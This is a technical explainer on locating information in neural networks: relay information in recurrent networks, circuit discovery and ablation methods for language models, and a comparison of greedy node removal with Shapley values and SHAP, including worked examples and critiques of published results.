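The hidden activations in the MNIST networks depend only on the current image. In a recurrent network, the hidden nodes receive their previous states along with the current input, so their activations depend on the whole sequence so far.

*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) illustrates the problem using a network that reads a series of −1s, 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. Its hidden states hold the history of all the inputs, so the relay method doesn't apply. But if the network only has to report at the end whether the total was positive or negative, there is one label and one answer, with the hidden states between them, and the method may work.

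### Relay information at each time step

Suppose the network has received its last informative input and gets only zeros until it has to answer. Its hidden states at step t then determine its states at step t + 1, and so on up to the output:

label X → Y_t → Y_(t+1) → … → output X_out

This is the same kind of chain as in the MNIST network. At any step, one can divide the nodes into a relay set and a remainder and calculate

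I_R(t) = I(X;X_out;Y_R(t)|Y_0(t)).

Hintze and colleagues apply the method separately at each time step, so they can see whether the information moves between nodes. Once the inputs have ended, the layer as a whole can't gain information about the label, by the data processing inequality, but a single node can because other nodes may pass information to it.

According to the methods section, relay information is calculated only after all the inputs have arrived, yet some of the maps start earlier. Starting earlier is still valid if the network has to remember several independent facts. Once fact A has arrived, later inputs about facts B and C are unrelated to it, so the hidden states already contain all the information the network will ever have about A.

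### Three architectures and two tasks

A plain recurrent network (RNN) recomputes every hidden node at each step from the new input and all the previous hidden states. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each node also has a cell state s, which changes according to

s_t = f_t s_(t−1) + i_t c_t.

Here c_t is a new candidate value, and f_t and i_t are gates between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value stays and how much of the new one enters. When f_t is 1 and i_t is 0, the cell state does not change. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer gates and no separate cell state.

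Hintze and colleagues gave each network 12 recurrent nodes and three outputs, one for each of three yes/no facts. In the memory task, the outputs have to indicate whether each of three sensors deviated upwards or downwards from a mean. In the block task, a block moves in front of a camera, and the network has to classify the block's size, direction and brightness. The block task is harder because the network has to combine several sensors and time steps. Both tasks are artificial, although Hintze and colleagues mention real-world data in their abstract.

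The networks received blank inputs before they had to answer. Five of the six delay conditions used a fixed number of blanks, from one to five, and in the sixth the number varied at random within that range. Each condition had 20 networks of each type for each task, making 720 across all six conditions. Hintze and colleagues stopped training a network when it reached 98% accuracy and replaced any that hadn't done so after 2,000 passes through the data.

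The researchers ranked the nodes with the greedy search, which takes 78 evaluations for each fact and time step. They could have checked the results with an exhaustive search. They describe that search as prohibitive for large networks, but 12 nodes form only 4,095 sets, and scoring all of them for every network would take about 20 hours per time step at the speed of the exhaustive search on MNIST.

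### Knocking out recurrent nodes

To test the rankings, Hintze and colleagues set groups of nodes to zero at the step after the last informative input. They began with all 12 nodes, then used smaller and smaller groups, ending with only the most informative node. They preferred these knockouts to adding noise because noise in one node reaches all the others at the next step. LSTM cell states also have no fixed range, so the same noise would affect different types of network differently.

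In all three types of network and both tasks, knocking out the nodes that ranked highest for one fact reduced accuracy for that fact more than for the other two. The other two facts are a good control because the same knockout could have damaged any of the three answers. The paper presents the results only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Hintze and colleagues also announce a comparison with randomly selected nodes, but their knockout results don't include it.

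A knockout at a single step is milder than removing a node permanently. At the next step, the network computes a new state for the node from the other nodes, so the node can recover the lost information if one of them holds a copy. In an LSTM, each node passes on both its cell state and the activation calculated from it, and the paper doesn't specify whether a knockout clears both.

### Does the information move?

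To follow the information over time, Hintze and colleagues delivered the three facts of the memory task at steps 4, 7 and 10. In GRUs and LSTMs, the information about a fact took about three steps to settle and then stayed in the same nodes. In plain RNNs, it kept moving to different nodes. Averaged over 20 networks, maps from different time steps were also less alike in RNNs than in GRUs or LSTMs.

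Hintze and colleagues consider this movement of information characteristic of RNNs and think it may help explain why these networks do worse on tasks with long delays. But the movement appeared only in RNNs trained with a fixed delay. RNNs trained with random delays kept information in place much as GRUs and LSTMs did, which suggests that training matters at least as much as architecture.

A likely reason is that the output layer uses the same weights at every step. If the answer is always due three steps after the last input, the information only has to be in the right nodes at that step. If the answer may be due anywhere from one to five steps after the last input, the output layer must be able to read the information at any of those steps, which is easier if it stays in the same nodes. GRUs and LSTMs can use their gates to keep values constant, so they may keep information in the same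 nodes even when the task doesn't require it.

All these RNNs also reached 98% accuracy, so they moved information without losing it. The number of training runs that failed to reach 98% would be better evidence of whether RNNs have trouble remembering, but the paper doesn't report it.

Some of the movement could also come from the search, because the maps show running totals of losses, which depend on the removal order. If two nodes hold near-copies of a fact, a tiny difference can reverse their order from one step to the next, and the map changes although both nodes still hold the information. The same search gave stable maps for GRUs and LSTMs, so it doesn't always cause this problem, but RNNs may have more near-copies. Mapping each node's unconditional information would avoid depending on the removal order, but it would miss encrypted information.

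### Several facts in one node

In all three types of network, each fact was spread over several nodes, and some nodes held information about more than one fact. Hintze and colleagues give the example of a node whose activation could be negative for dark blocks and positive for bright ones, with a magnitude close to 0.2 for small blocks and 1.0 for large ones.

With two clusters, the k-means rounding from the 2023 paper would separate the negative activations from the positive ones, so the resulting bit would hold all the information about brightness and none about size. The rounding would need four clusters to capture both. If the 2025 analysis used the same rounding, it may have underestimated how many facts the nodes share.

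Hintze and colleagues also used the ranking to simplify a two-dimensional projection of one RNN's 12 hidden activations. The hidden states formed eight clusters, one for each combination of the three facts. They report that these clusters became clearer when they removed the least informative nodes first than when they removed nodes at random. But this result comes from a single network, and the caption reverses how to interpret two of the three measures of clarity. A lower Davies–Bouldin score and a higher Calinski–Harabasz score indicate better separation.

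Rounding is unnecessary if the network itself uses binary activations. Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, trained LSTMs of this kind, with as few as 10 nodes per layer. Such a layer has at most 1,024 patterns, so simple counting gives reliable estimates. (The cell states are still continuous and can hold information that the binary activations lack.)

Kopp and colleagues measured the entropy of the whole layer rather than of individual nodes, and found that it often fell towards the end of a sequence. They argue that training favours simple final states, and that this simplification spreads to earlier steps because the network uses the same weights at every step. In one 150-step experiment, the entropy was 3.5 bits at both step 140 and step 150. When an extra input marked the final step, the entropy was 5.2 bits at step 140 and 3.4 bits at step 150. As with the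 random delays, the timing cues available to the network affect how it stores information.

### From 12 nodes to 4,096

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with openly available weights, represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 4,096 numbers at every layer. If each number counts as a node, a complete greedy search of one layer for one token takes 8,390,656 evaluations. At the speeds reported for the two MNIST searches, this would take one to two weeks for ten facts, so computing time alone doesn't rule out the search.

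The shortage of data is a bigger problem. Even with activations rounded to 0 or 1, 4,096 nodes have about 10^1233 possible patterns. Suppose somebody records the activations for a million texts, and the nodes switch on and off independently. Every text will have its own pattern until only about 40 nodes are left, so any larger set will seem to determine the label perfectly. A search that tracks unconditional information would therefore remove more than 4,000 nodes in arbitrary order, at an estimated loss of zero, and could easily discard the nodes that matter.

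With relay information, the search fails at the other end. Once the remainder contains about 40 nodes, it seems to determine the label, so the score falls to zero and all later removals tie. Real nodes are correlated, so patterns would repeat more often than this estimate implies. But a language model's layer represents much more about a text than the one fact under study, so it probably has more effective states than the MNIST network.

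There is also a way around each layer. Language models are transformers, in which attention heads and blocks of ordinary nodes add their results to a running sum, the residual stream. Information already in the stream can bypass the nodes in any one block. If Y now stands for the nodes in a block and the model always answers correctly, the output equals the label, and relay information becomes

I_R = H(X|Y_0) − H(X|Y_R,Y_0) = I(X;Y_R|Y_0).

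The formula no longer includes the output, so nodes that hold the label get the same score whether the model computes its answer from them or from a copy in the residual stream.

Such bypasses can carry most of the information a model needs. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found that ablating an entire block of ordinary nodes, or an entire attention layer, in the image-recognition transformer ViT-B reduced performance by only about 10%. One could analyse the residual stream, which nothing bypasses, but then each token in the text adds another 4,096 nodes.

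### Components that take over after an ablation

Ablation doesn't require counting patterns, which makes it more practical for large models. But other components may compensate for the ablated ones. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023.

In a well-known example from GPT-2-small, attention heads called name movers supply the name that completes a sentence about Mary and John going to a shop. If an experimenter ablates these heads, backup heads supply it instead. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored both groups by replacing their activations with those from a different prompt and measuring how far the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell. The backups scored 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14, so these scores rank the two groups in the wrong order.

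To correct for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept some of the later components, which they call witnesses, at their normal activations during each ablation so that they couldn't compensate. Over many choices of witnesses, the main name movers scored an average of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Removing nodes from a table of recorded activations never triggers compensation, because the model keeps running normally. This is an advantage over ablation, but it also means that the table contains no record of what a backup head would do if the main heads failed. If the backup head holds no information about the answer until then, no calculation on the table can find it.

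### Removing connections

ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, is the method for language models that most resembles the greedy search. It goes through the connections once and ablates those that have little effect on the output. It ablates a connection by giving the receiving component an activation from a different prompt. It measures loss as the change in the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

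Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC's results against circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. In a GPT-2-small task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had found. But ACDC runs the model separately for each connection it tests, which becomes very slow in larger models.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these losses at once. It doesn't remove anything during the search. For a component with activation h on the normal prompt and h′ on a different one, the estimate has the form

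(h − h′) × ∂L/∂h,

where L is the model's score on the task, usually the lead of the right answer over a wrong one. The derivative measures how quickly L changes as the activation changes, and a single backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for every component.

This works well if L changes in proportion to the activation, but it can fail when nodes are redundant. Suppose two nodes hold copies of a bit, both at 1, and we want to estimate the effect of changing both to 0. A smooth version of OR is h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂, and a smooth version of AND is h₁h₂. Changing both nodes lowers the output by 1 in either network.

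| Output | EAP score of each copy | Sum | Averaged-gradient score of each copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth OR | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smooth AND | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With OR, the derivative is zero because changing one copy slightly has no effect while the other is at 1. EAP-IG, a later version of EAP, averages the derivative over several points between the two prompts. Averaging over the whole path from 1 to 0 gives scores that add up to the true effect (last two columns).

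Researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections and measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they ablate everything else. A value of 1 normally means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 that it performs no better than a fully ablated one. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG on GPT-2-small and on Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models with three to four billion parameters, and chose the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness.

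Circuits can do much worse, especially on sentences that differ from those used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to select 5% of GPT-2's connections for the Mary and John task. The circuit scored only 0.07 on sentences with two people, the kind used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with three.

### Learning a ranking

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) learns a complete ranking by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give each component a score s_i. At every training step, the program chooses a number k at random and calculates a weight for each component,

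α_i = σ(s_i + c),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant c makes the weights add up to k. Each component then has a mixture of two activations, the normal one with weight α_i and one from a different prompt with weight 1 − α_i. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the right answer.

A larger k raises all the weights without changing their order, so each circuit is part of every larger one, as in the greedy search. Both methods therefore can't find the best set of every size if those sets don't fit inside one another. Unlike the greedy search, MAttr doesn't commit to early removals, because training can raise or lower any score until the end.

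When Arora and colleagues wrote their paper, MAttr led the public ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) with a score of 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. MIB combines 12 pairs of tasks and models, and Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means many partial circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does.

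This makes the lead weaker evidence that MAttr finds the components the model uses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues rescored MAttr's published circuits with a measure that also penalises circuits for exceeding the model's performance. The circuits scored a total of 1.0 out of a possible 12 over the 12 pairs, compared with 9.1 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the flaw in the benchmark's score and also report good results on a measure that counts only whether the right answer wins and gives more weight to small circuits.

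Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose JuntaLearner, which ablates the circuit instead of everything outside it. It repeatedly draws a set of attention heads, replaces their activations with those from a different prompt, and raises the heads' scores if the replacement is damaging. The sets start large and shrink during training, so heads that matter only in combination can score well.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in GPT-2-small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the damage from ablating the circuit, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. All three measures give more weight to small circuits. The table shows the averages, and higher values are better.

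| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ablating each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

(Ablating heads separately, EAP and EAP-IG can each rank heads with or without regard to the sign of the score. The table gives the results with the sign, which were better on average.)

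JuntaLearner scores only slightly higher than ablating each head separately, although that method ignores interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also chose JuntaLearner's settings by their median score on the same five tasks, which could account for the small difference. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, training it took 14 to 16 minutes, while ablating every head separately took 97 minutes. Witnesses were less useful than the name-mover example suggests, because keeping all the eligible later heads at their normal activations lowered all three scores on GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B.

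Kill, like relay information, concerns what the rest of the network can't supply, while faithfulness, like unconditional information, concerns what the set can supply alone. With two copies behind an OR, for example, one copy has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0. MAttr trains for faithfulness, so it is not surprising that it does relatively well on that measure and worse on kill.

### Can faithfulness identify the better circuit?

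All these methods use ablation to judge their results, but ablation changes the conditions in which the remaining components work. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits still has the higher faithfulness score. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the same answers as the whole model on new prompts. Among circuits found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and another method, Edge-SP, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

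Some of these reversals are probably minor. Geng and colleagues used 100 prompts to measure faithfulness and another 100 to compare answers, so chance could reverse the order of two similar circuits. They also measured faithfulness by predicted probabilities but judged the circuits by their answers, and these measures can rank circuits differently. When they made small and large changes to known circuits in four language-model tasks, the wrongly preferred circuit was on average only 1 to 4 percentage points worse, provided the replacement activations came from other prompts.

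The errors were much more serious with zeros as replacements. In the year-comparison task, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 53.4% of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 25.5 points. Geng and colleagues then selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the signals from the intact model, which corrected the order in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the altered conditions contributed to those errors. But their own standard has a similar weakness, because they also ablated the rest of the model when comparing answers.

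For this reason, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a set of programs for finding and testing circuits, uses several measures, including whether a circuit stays the same when the data is resampled.

### Decomposing contributions into groups

Ranking nodes individually is awkward if every node serves several functions. Melander and colleagues' contribution decomposition method (CODEC) instead searches for groups of nodes that act together, and a node can belong to more than one group.

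CODEC first estimates how much each hidden node contributes to the network's strongest output for each image. Like EAP-IG, it multiplies changes by derivatives averaged over several points, here between a baseline image and the real one. A very active node may contribute nothing, or contribute negatively by suppressing the output.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then represents each image's contributions as a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns, called modes. Training minimises the squared error ‖c − Dz‖², where c is the list of contributions for one image, D is the collection of modes and z is the list of their weights for that image. This is the only loss that CODEC tracks, and computing it doesn't require removing any nodes. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the modes explained 85% of the variance in the contributions on average.

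Melander and colleagues used ablation to validate the modes. For each of 1,000 image classes, they found the mode whose weights correlated best with the class. They either ablated the channels with the largest weights in that mode or kept only those channels. (A channel is a group of nodes that detect the same feature at different positions in the image.) For the black widow spider, they used the two best modes. Ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise the spider but hardly affected other classes.

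The analysis was repeated with activations in place of contributions. Across the classes, destroying recognition of the chosen class required removing fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. This supports the claim that contributions are better than activations at identifying the nodes a network uses.

The results for ViT-B, the transformer, were weaker but included a case of correlation without dependence. In its residual stream, activation modes correlated more strongly with the classes than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the model, ablating the activation modes for a class harmed performance on other classes more than on that class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these nodes represent a class while suppressing it in the output.

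No one has run a comparable test of CODEC on a language model. Melander and colleagues measured only how long it takes to calculate contributions in Gemma-3n, which has 5.4 billion parameters. A 128-token text took about 8 seconds with averaged derivatives and 0.7 seconds with a simpler estimate. They didn't extract any modes from the model or ablate any of its nodes, so the timings show only that the first stage is computationally feasible.

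## Comparing the greedy order with Shapley values and SHAP

The greedy search measures how much information is lost by removing a node after certain others have gone, but the loss can be quite different at another point in the order. If two nodes carry copies of the same bit, removing the first loses nothing, while removing the second loses the whole bit. Shapley values average over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 in game theory, the mathematical study of how people compete and cooperate, as a way to divide a group's reward among its members. To apply them to a network, one treats the hidden nodes as the members and some score for sets of nodes as the reward.

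### The formula and the four conditions

Let v(S) be the score of a set S, for example its unconditional information, with v = 0 for the empty set. In a layer of N nodes, the Shapley value of node i is

φ_i = (1/N) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain node i, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Put the nodes in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the score rises when node i joins. The average rise over all N! orders is φ_i.

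This is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The values of all the nodes add up to the score of the full set.
- A node that never changes the score gets zero.
- Two nodes that are interchangeable in every set get the same value.
- If one score is the sum of two others, each node's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, adapt Shapley's proof of this to the nodes of a network. It begins with very simple scores, one for each group of nodes R, that are 1 if every node in R is present and 0 otherwise. The first three conditions leave only one way to divide such a score, which is to give each node in R an equal share and all other nodes nothing. Any score at all is a weighted sum of these simple ones, with weights

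c_R = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of R. The fourth condition then fixes every node's value.

With two copies of a fair bit, the weights are 1 for each node alone and −1 for the pair, so each node gets 1 − ½ = ½ bit. With a key and an encrypted bit, the weights are 0 for each node alone and 1 for the pair, so each node again gets ½ bit. The Shapley values are the same in both networks, even though the pair's weight is negative in the first and positive in the second.

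### Values for the shared examples

The table gives Shapley values in bits for the earlier examples, using unconditional information as the score. The last column gives the node that a greedy search with the same score removes first.

| Network | Shapley values | Greedy search removes first |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, one idle node | 1, 0 | The idle node |
| Two copies | 0.5, 0.5 | Either (tie) |
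| Key and encrypted bit | 0.5, 0.5 | Either (tie) |
| Three exact detectors (Y_a, Y_b, Y_c) | 0.563, 0.469, 0.469 | Any (tie) |
| Three detectors, Y_a wrong 1% of the time | 0.517, 0.492, 0.492 | Y_a |

For the exact detectors, Y_a adds 1 bit when it comes first, 0.689 bits when it comes second and nothing when it comes last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0.689 + 0)/3 = 0.563 bits. In the last row, Y_a has the highest Shapley value, but the greedy search has to remove it first. The greedy choice depends only on the fact that Y_b and Y_c together can replace Y_a, while the Shapley value also reflects that Y_a is the best single node.

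The copies and the encrypted pair get the same values for a general reason. For two nodes, the parts of partial information decomposition give

φ_1 = U_1 + (R + S)/2.

Each node's Shapley value is its unique information plus half of the redundant information R and half of the synergistic information S. R and S enter the values only as the sum R + S, so even exact values can't separate them.

### Relay information gives the same values

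The choice between unconditional and relay information made a large difference to the greedy search, but it does not change the Shapley values when the classifier is perfect.

Relay information is then the information of the whole layer minus that of the remainder:

I_R(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S),

where v is unconditional information, N stands for the full set of nodes and N \ S for the nodes outside S. Game theorists call a score of this form the dual of v. When node i joins the relay set, relay information rises by

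I_R(S ∪ i) − I_R(S) = v(N \ S) − v(N \ (S ∪ i)).

The right-hand side is the unconditional information that node i adds to the nodes still outside the relay set, which are the nodes after i in the order. Reversing the order puts those nodes before i, so the right-hand side is node i's contribution to unconditional information in the reversed order. The average includes every order and its reverse, so the two averages are equal.

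The greedy orders still differ. With the slightly noisy Y_a, a search that tracks unconditional information removes Y_a first. A search that tracks relay information first removes either Y_b or Y_c, because each holds less information alone than Y_a does, then removes Y_a and keeps the other until last. Both scores give Shapley values of 0.517 for Y_a and 0.492 each for Y_b and Y_c. The first step of the unconditional search measures what each node adds to all the others, while the first step of the relay search measures what each node holds alone. Shapley values include both of these extremes and the set sizes between them, and give every size the same weight.

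The equality fails if the classifier makes mistakes. The Shapley values for unconditional information sum to the information the hidden layer holds about the label, while those for relay information sum to the information that reaches the output, which may be less. In the earlier example where a thick pen stroke flips the answer, one node holds the label's bit and another detects thick strokes. Their Shapley values are 1 and 0 bits with unconditional information, but 0.77 and −0.23 bits with relay information. The negative value is useful because it shows that the stroke node makes the answers worse. Shapley values for unconditional information are never negative, since adding a node never reduces that information.

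### SHAP: dividing up one prediction

Most people who use Shapley values in machine learning apply them to a model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a single prediction among the input features. For example, suppose a classifier's output for "7" averages 0.1 over all images but is 0.9 for one particular image. SHAP divides the difference of 0.8 among that image's pixels, and a pixel that lowers the output gets a negative share.

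The score of a set of pixels S is the prediction one would expect from those pixels alone,

v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S],

where f is the model and z_S are the known pixel values. This expectation is difficult to calculate because it requires knowing how the missing pixels depend on the known ones. Lundberg and Lee simplify it by assuming that the features are independent, so that one can fill in missing pixels from other images. A further option is to treat the model as linear and fill in each missing pixel with its average.

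They also found a faster way to calculate the values, Kernel SHAP. It scores many sets of features and fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per feature. If a set with k of the M features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M,k) k (M − k)],

the coefficients are the Shapley values. With 20 features, a set of one has a weight of 0.05 and a set of ten about one millionth, so very small and very large sets count most. Lundberg and Lee found that this needs fewer runs of the model than sampling orders for similar accuracy. Nothing in the calculation requires the features to be inputs, so it would work for hidden nodes too.

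For the last hidden layer there is an even simpler formula. If we assume independence, hidden node j's share of an output node's weighted sum for one image is

w_j (h_j − E[h_j]),

its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation. The node that is always 1.0 correctly gets zero. But averaging these shares over all images gives zero for every node, because each is as much above its average as below it. To rank the nodes across the whole dataset, one has to ignore the signs or choose a score that describes the whole network, such as accuracy or information.

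The independence assumption can also change which node gets the credit. Suppose two nodes hold copies of a fair bit and the output depends only on node 1. When the bit is 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The definition of SHAP gives each node 0.25, because the output can be predicted from either node. The approximation that assumes independence gives 0.5 to node 1 and nothing to node 2, because changing node 2 alone doesn't affect the output. The approximation is therefore arguably better here for locating what the network uses.

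### Knocking out combinations of nodes

Researchers had used Shapley values to locate functions in networks long before SHAP. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues presented multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). An experimenter disables many combinations of elements and measures how well the system performs each time. v(S) is the system's performance when only the elements in S are intact.

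They demonstrated it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys (eel-like fish) and on experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) applied the method to evolved networks, which are relatives of Markov Brains. These networks were controllers with up to 100 neural elements that had evolved to forage.

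Nobody can test every combination in living animals. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed experiments on the worm *C. elegans* in which a laser had destroyed some of eight pairs of sensory neurons. The experiments measured how reliably the worms found a chemical attractant. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and a regression model predicted the other 225. On combinations left out of the fitting, the model explained 65–80% of the variance, depending on the attractant. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions because errors tend to cancel in the average. Random errors do tend to cancel, but an error that the model makes whenever a certain pair is intact would not.

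One pair, called ASE, contributed most for all four attractants. Another, ASH, had a negative value, which means the worms did better on average without it. Later experiments gave this some support by linking ASH to avoiding toxic chemicals.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show how much single knockouts can miss. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They knocked out every node and every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

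Knocking out node 0 alone had almost no effect on the score, yet node 0 had the highest Shapley value. The single knockouts were already a sign of a problem, because cutting only node 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, while removing the whole node, with that connection and ten others, was harmless. Probably some of the node's effects cancel or other nodes can make up for its loss.

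The first step of greedy ablation uses the same single knockouts, so it could easily discard node 0 at the start. Node 0 would then rank last, although Shapley values rank it first.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou applied the approach to Inception-v3, a large image classifier with 17,216 filters (also called channels). They removed each filter by fixing its output at its average over many images, and used the network's accuracy as the score.

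Three shortcuts made this feasible. The first was to sample random orders of removal instead of trying all of them. The second was to stop each order once accuracy had fallen below a threshold and count all later contributions as zero. The third was to stop sampling a filter as soon as it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. In a smaller network, the third shortcut reduced the number of samples to 8.7% of what plain sampling needed, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the full one.

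Knocking out the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and knocking out the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Knocking out 20 random filters made no difference, but random removal is a weak baseline in a network of this size. Neuron conductance, a method based on derivatives, is a better baseline, and it needed about twice as many filters to bring accuracy down to chance. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for one class, such as zebras. Knocking out the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class harmed performance on that class more than knocking out the filters that were most harmful to remove individually. They didn't compare Shapley values with a greedy search.

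Because the score can be anything measurable, the same program can find harmful filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to identify gender from photographs of faces, and scored it on a separate set of faces balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. They measured this on photographs they hadn't used to calculate the values, which is good evidence that these filters did reduce accuracy. A search on unconditional information could not have found them.

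They also trained a SqueezeNet with dropout. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and it was more robust to losing its highest-valued filters. This is expected if dropout creates redundancy, because redundant filters share credit. But removing the top 30 filters ruined this network too.

Researchers have since extended multi-perturbation analysis to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model made of many expert sub-networks, and to networks that generate images. This version calculates a unit's contribution to each element of the output, such as each pixel, rather than a single number for the unit. Researchers used it to find experts in Mixtral that specialise in particular languages.

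### A sequence of sets or a division of credit

A greedy search produces a sequence of sets, each contained in the previous one, while Shapley values give each node a share of the total. A greedy removal sequence, read backwards, is one of the N! orders that a Shapley value averages over. The losses along any single order add up to the total, as Shapley values do, but the running totals that Hintze and Adami use as importance scores do not.

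The four-node example shows the difference. Y1 holds bit A, Y2 holds bit B, Y3 copies Y1, and Y4 is constant.

| Node | Greedy loss, unconditional | Greedy loss, relay | Running total, unconditional | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Y4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The identical nodes Y1 and Y3 get the same Shapley value, without a tie-breaking rule. When 20 nodes each hold one independent bit, each node gets a Shapley value of 1 bit, whereas the greedy order's running totals range from 1 to 20 bits.

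The nodes with the highest Shapley values don't always make a good set. Suppose the label consists of a fair bit A and an independent yes/no fact B that is true one time in ten. Two nodes hold copies of A and a third holds B. The Shapley values are 0.5 bits for each copy of A and 0.47 bits for the node with B, so the top two nodes are the copies, which together hold 1 bit. A greedy search on unconditional information first removes one copy at no loss and keeps a pair that holds 1.47 bits. Removing the lowest-valued node and then recalculating the Shapley values wouldn't help, because the node with B would still be removed first.

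When no single ranking gives the best set of nodes at every size, ranking by Shapley value fails too. In the earlier example of an encrypted pair and a third node that matches the label four times out of five, the key and the encrypted bit get 0.41 bits each and the third node gets 0.19 bits. The top two nodes are the best pair, but the best single node is the third one, which ranks last.

### What the calculations cost

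Computing exact Shapley values requires the score of every set, and the 24-hour exhaustive search on the MNIST networks already calculates these scores. Anyone who repeats that search could get exact Shapley values with almost no extra computation.

Sampling random orders is faster than scoring every set. Each order takes 20 evaluations, so 1,000 orders take 20,000, or less than an hour at the speed of the greedy search. For a single numeral, a node's contribution to unconditional information always lies between 0 and 0.47 bits, so the standard error with 1,000 orders is at most 0.0074 bits. This may not be precise enough to rank nodes with nearly equal values. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and guaranteeing a standard error of 0.001 bits would take 55,000 orders, which is more work than scoring every set. The greedy search needs only 210 evaluations and has no error from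 sampling orders, but errors in the information estimates affect both methods.

For large networks, a greedy search needs more evaluations than sampling, because its evaluations grow with the square of the number of nodes, while those for sampling a fixed number of orders grow only in proportion to it. With 1,000 orders, the two methods need the same number of evaluations at about 2,000 nodes. A complete greedy search of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters would take 148 million evaluations. Ghorbani and Zou used 3,000 orders and stopped most of them before removing 1,500 filters, so they needed at most about 4.5 million. (They report about 45 million forward passes, which doesn't match these figures.) Their computation still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

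### Are Shapley values good explanations?

The uniqueness proof, often the main argument for Shapley values, shows only that they follow from the four conditions. Those conditions clearly make sense for sharing money, but less clearly for explaining a network. The fourth condition is convenient if the score is accuracy. In an example from Ghorbani and Zou, several hospitals can each calculate the nodes' values on their own patients and combine the results without sharing data. Information about the label doesn't add up this way, because the yes/no questions about the ten numerals overlap.

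A more practical problem is that duplication makes an important function look unimportant. If ten nodes hold copies of one bit, each gets a Shapley value of 0.1 bits and ranks below a node with 0.2 bits of unique information. Treating the copies as a single player fixes this, much as Kaufman and colleagues treated each pair of neurons as one element, but it requires knowing beforehand which nodes are copies.

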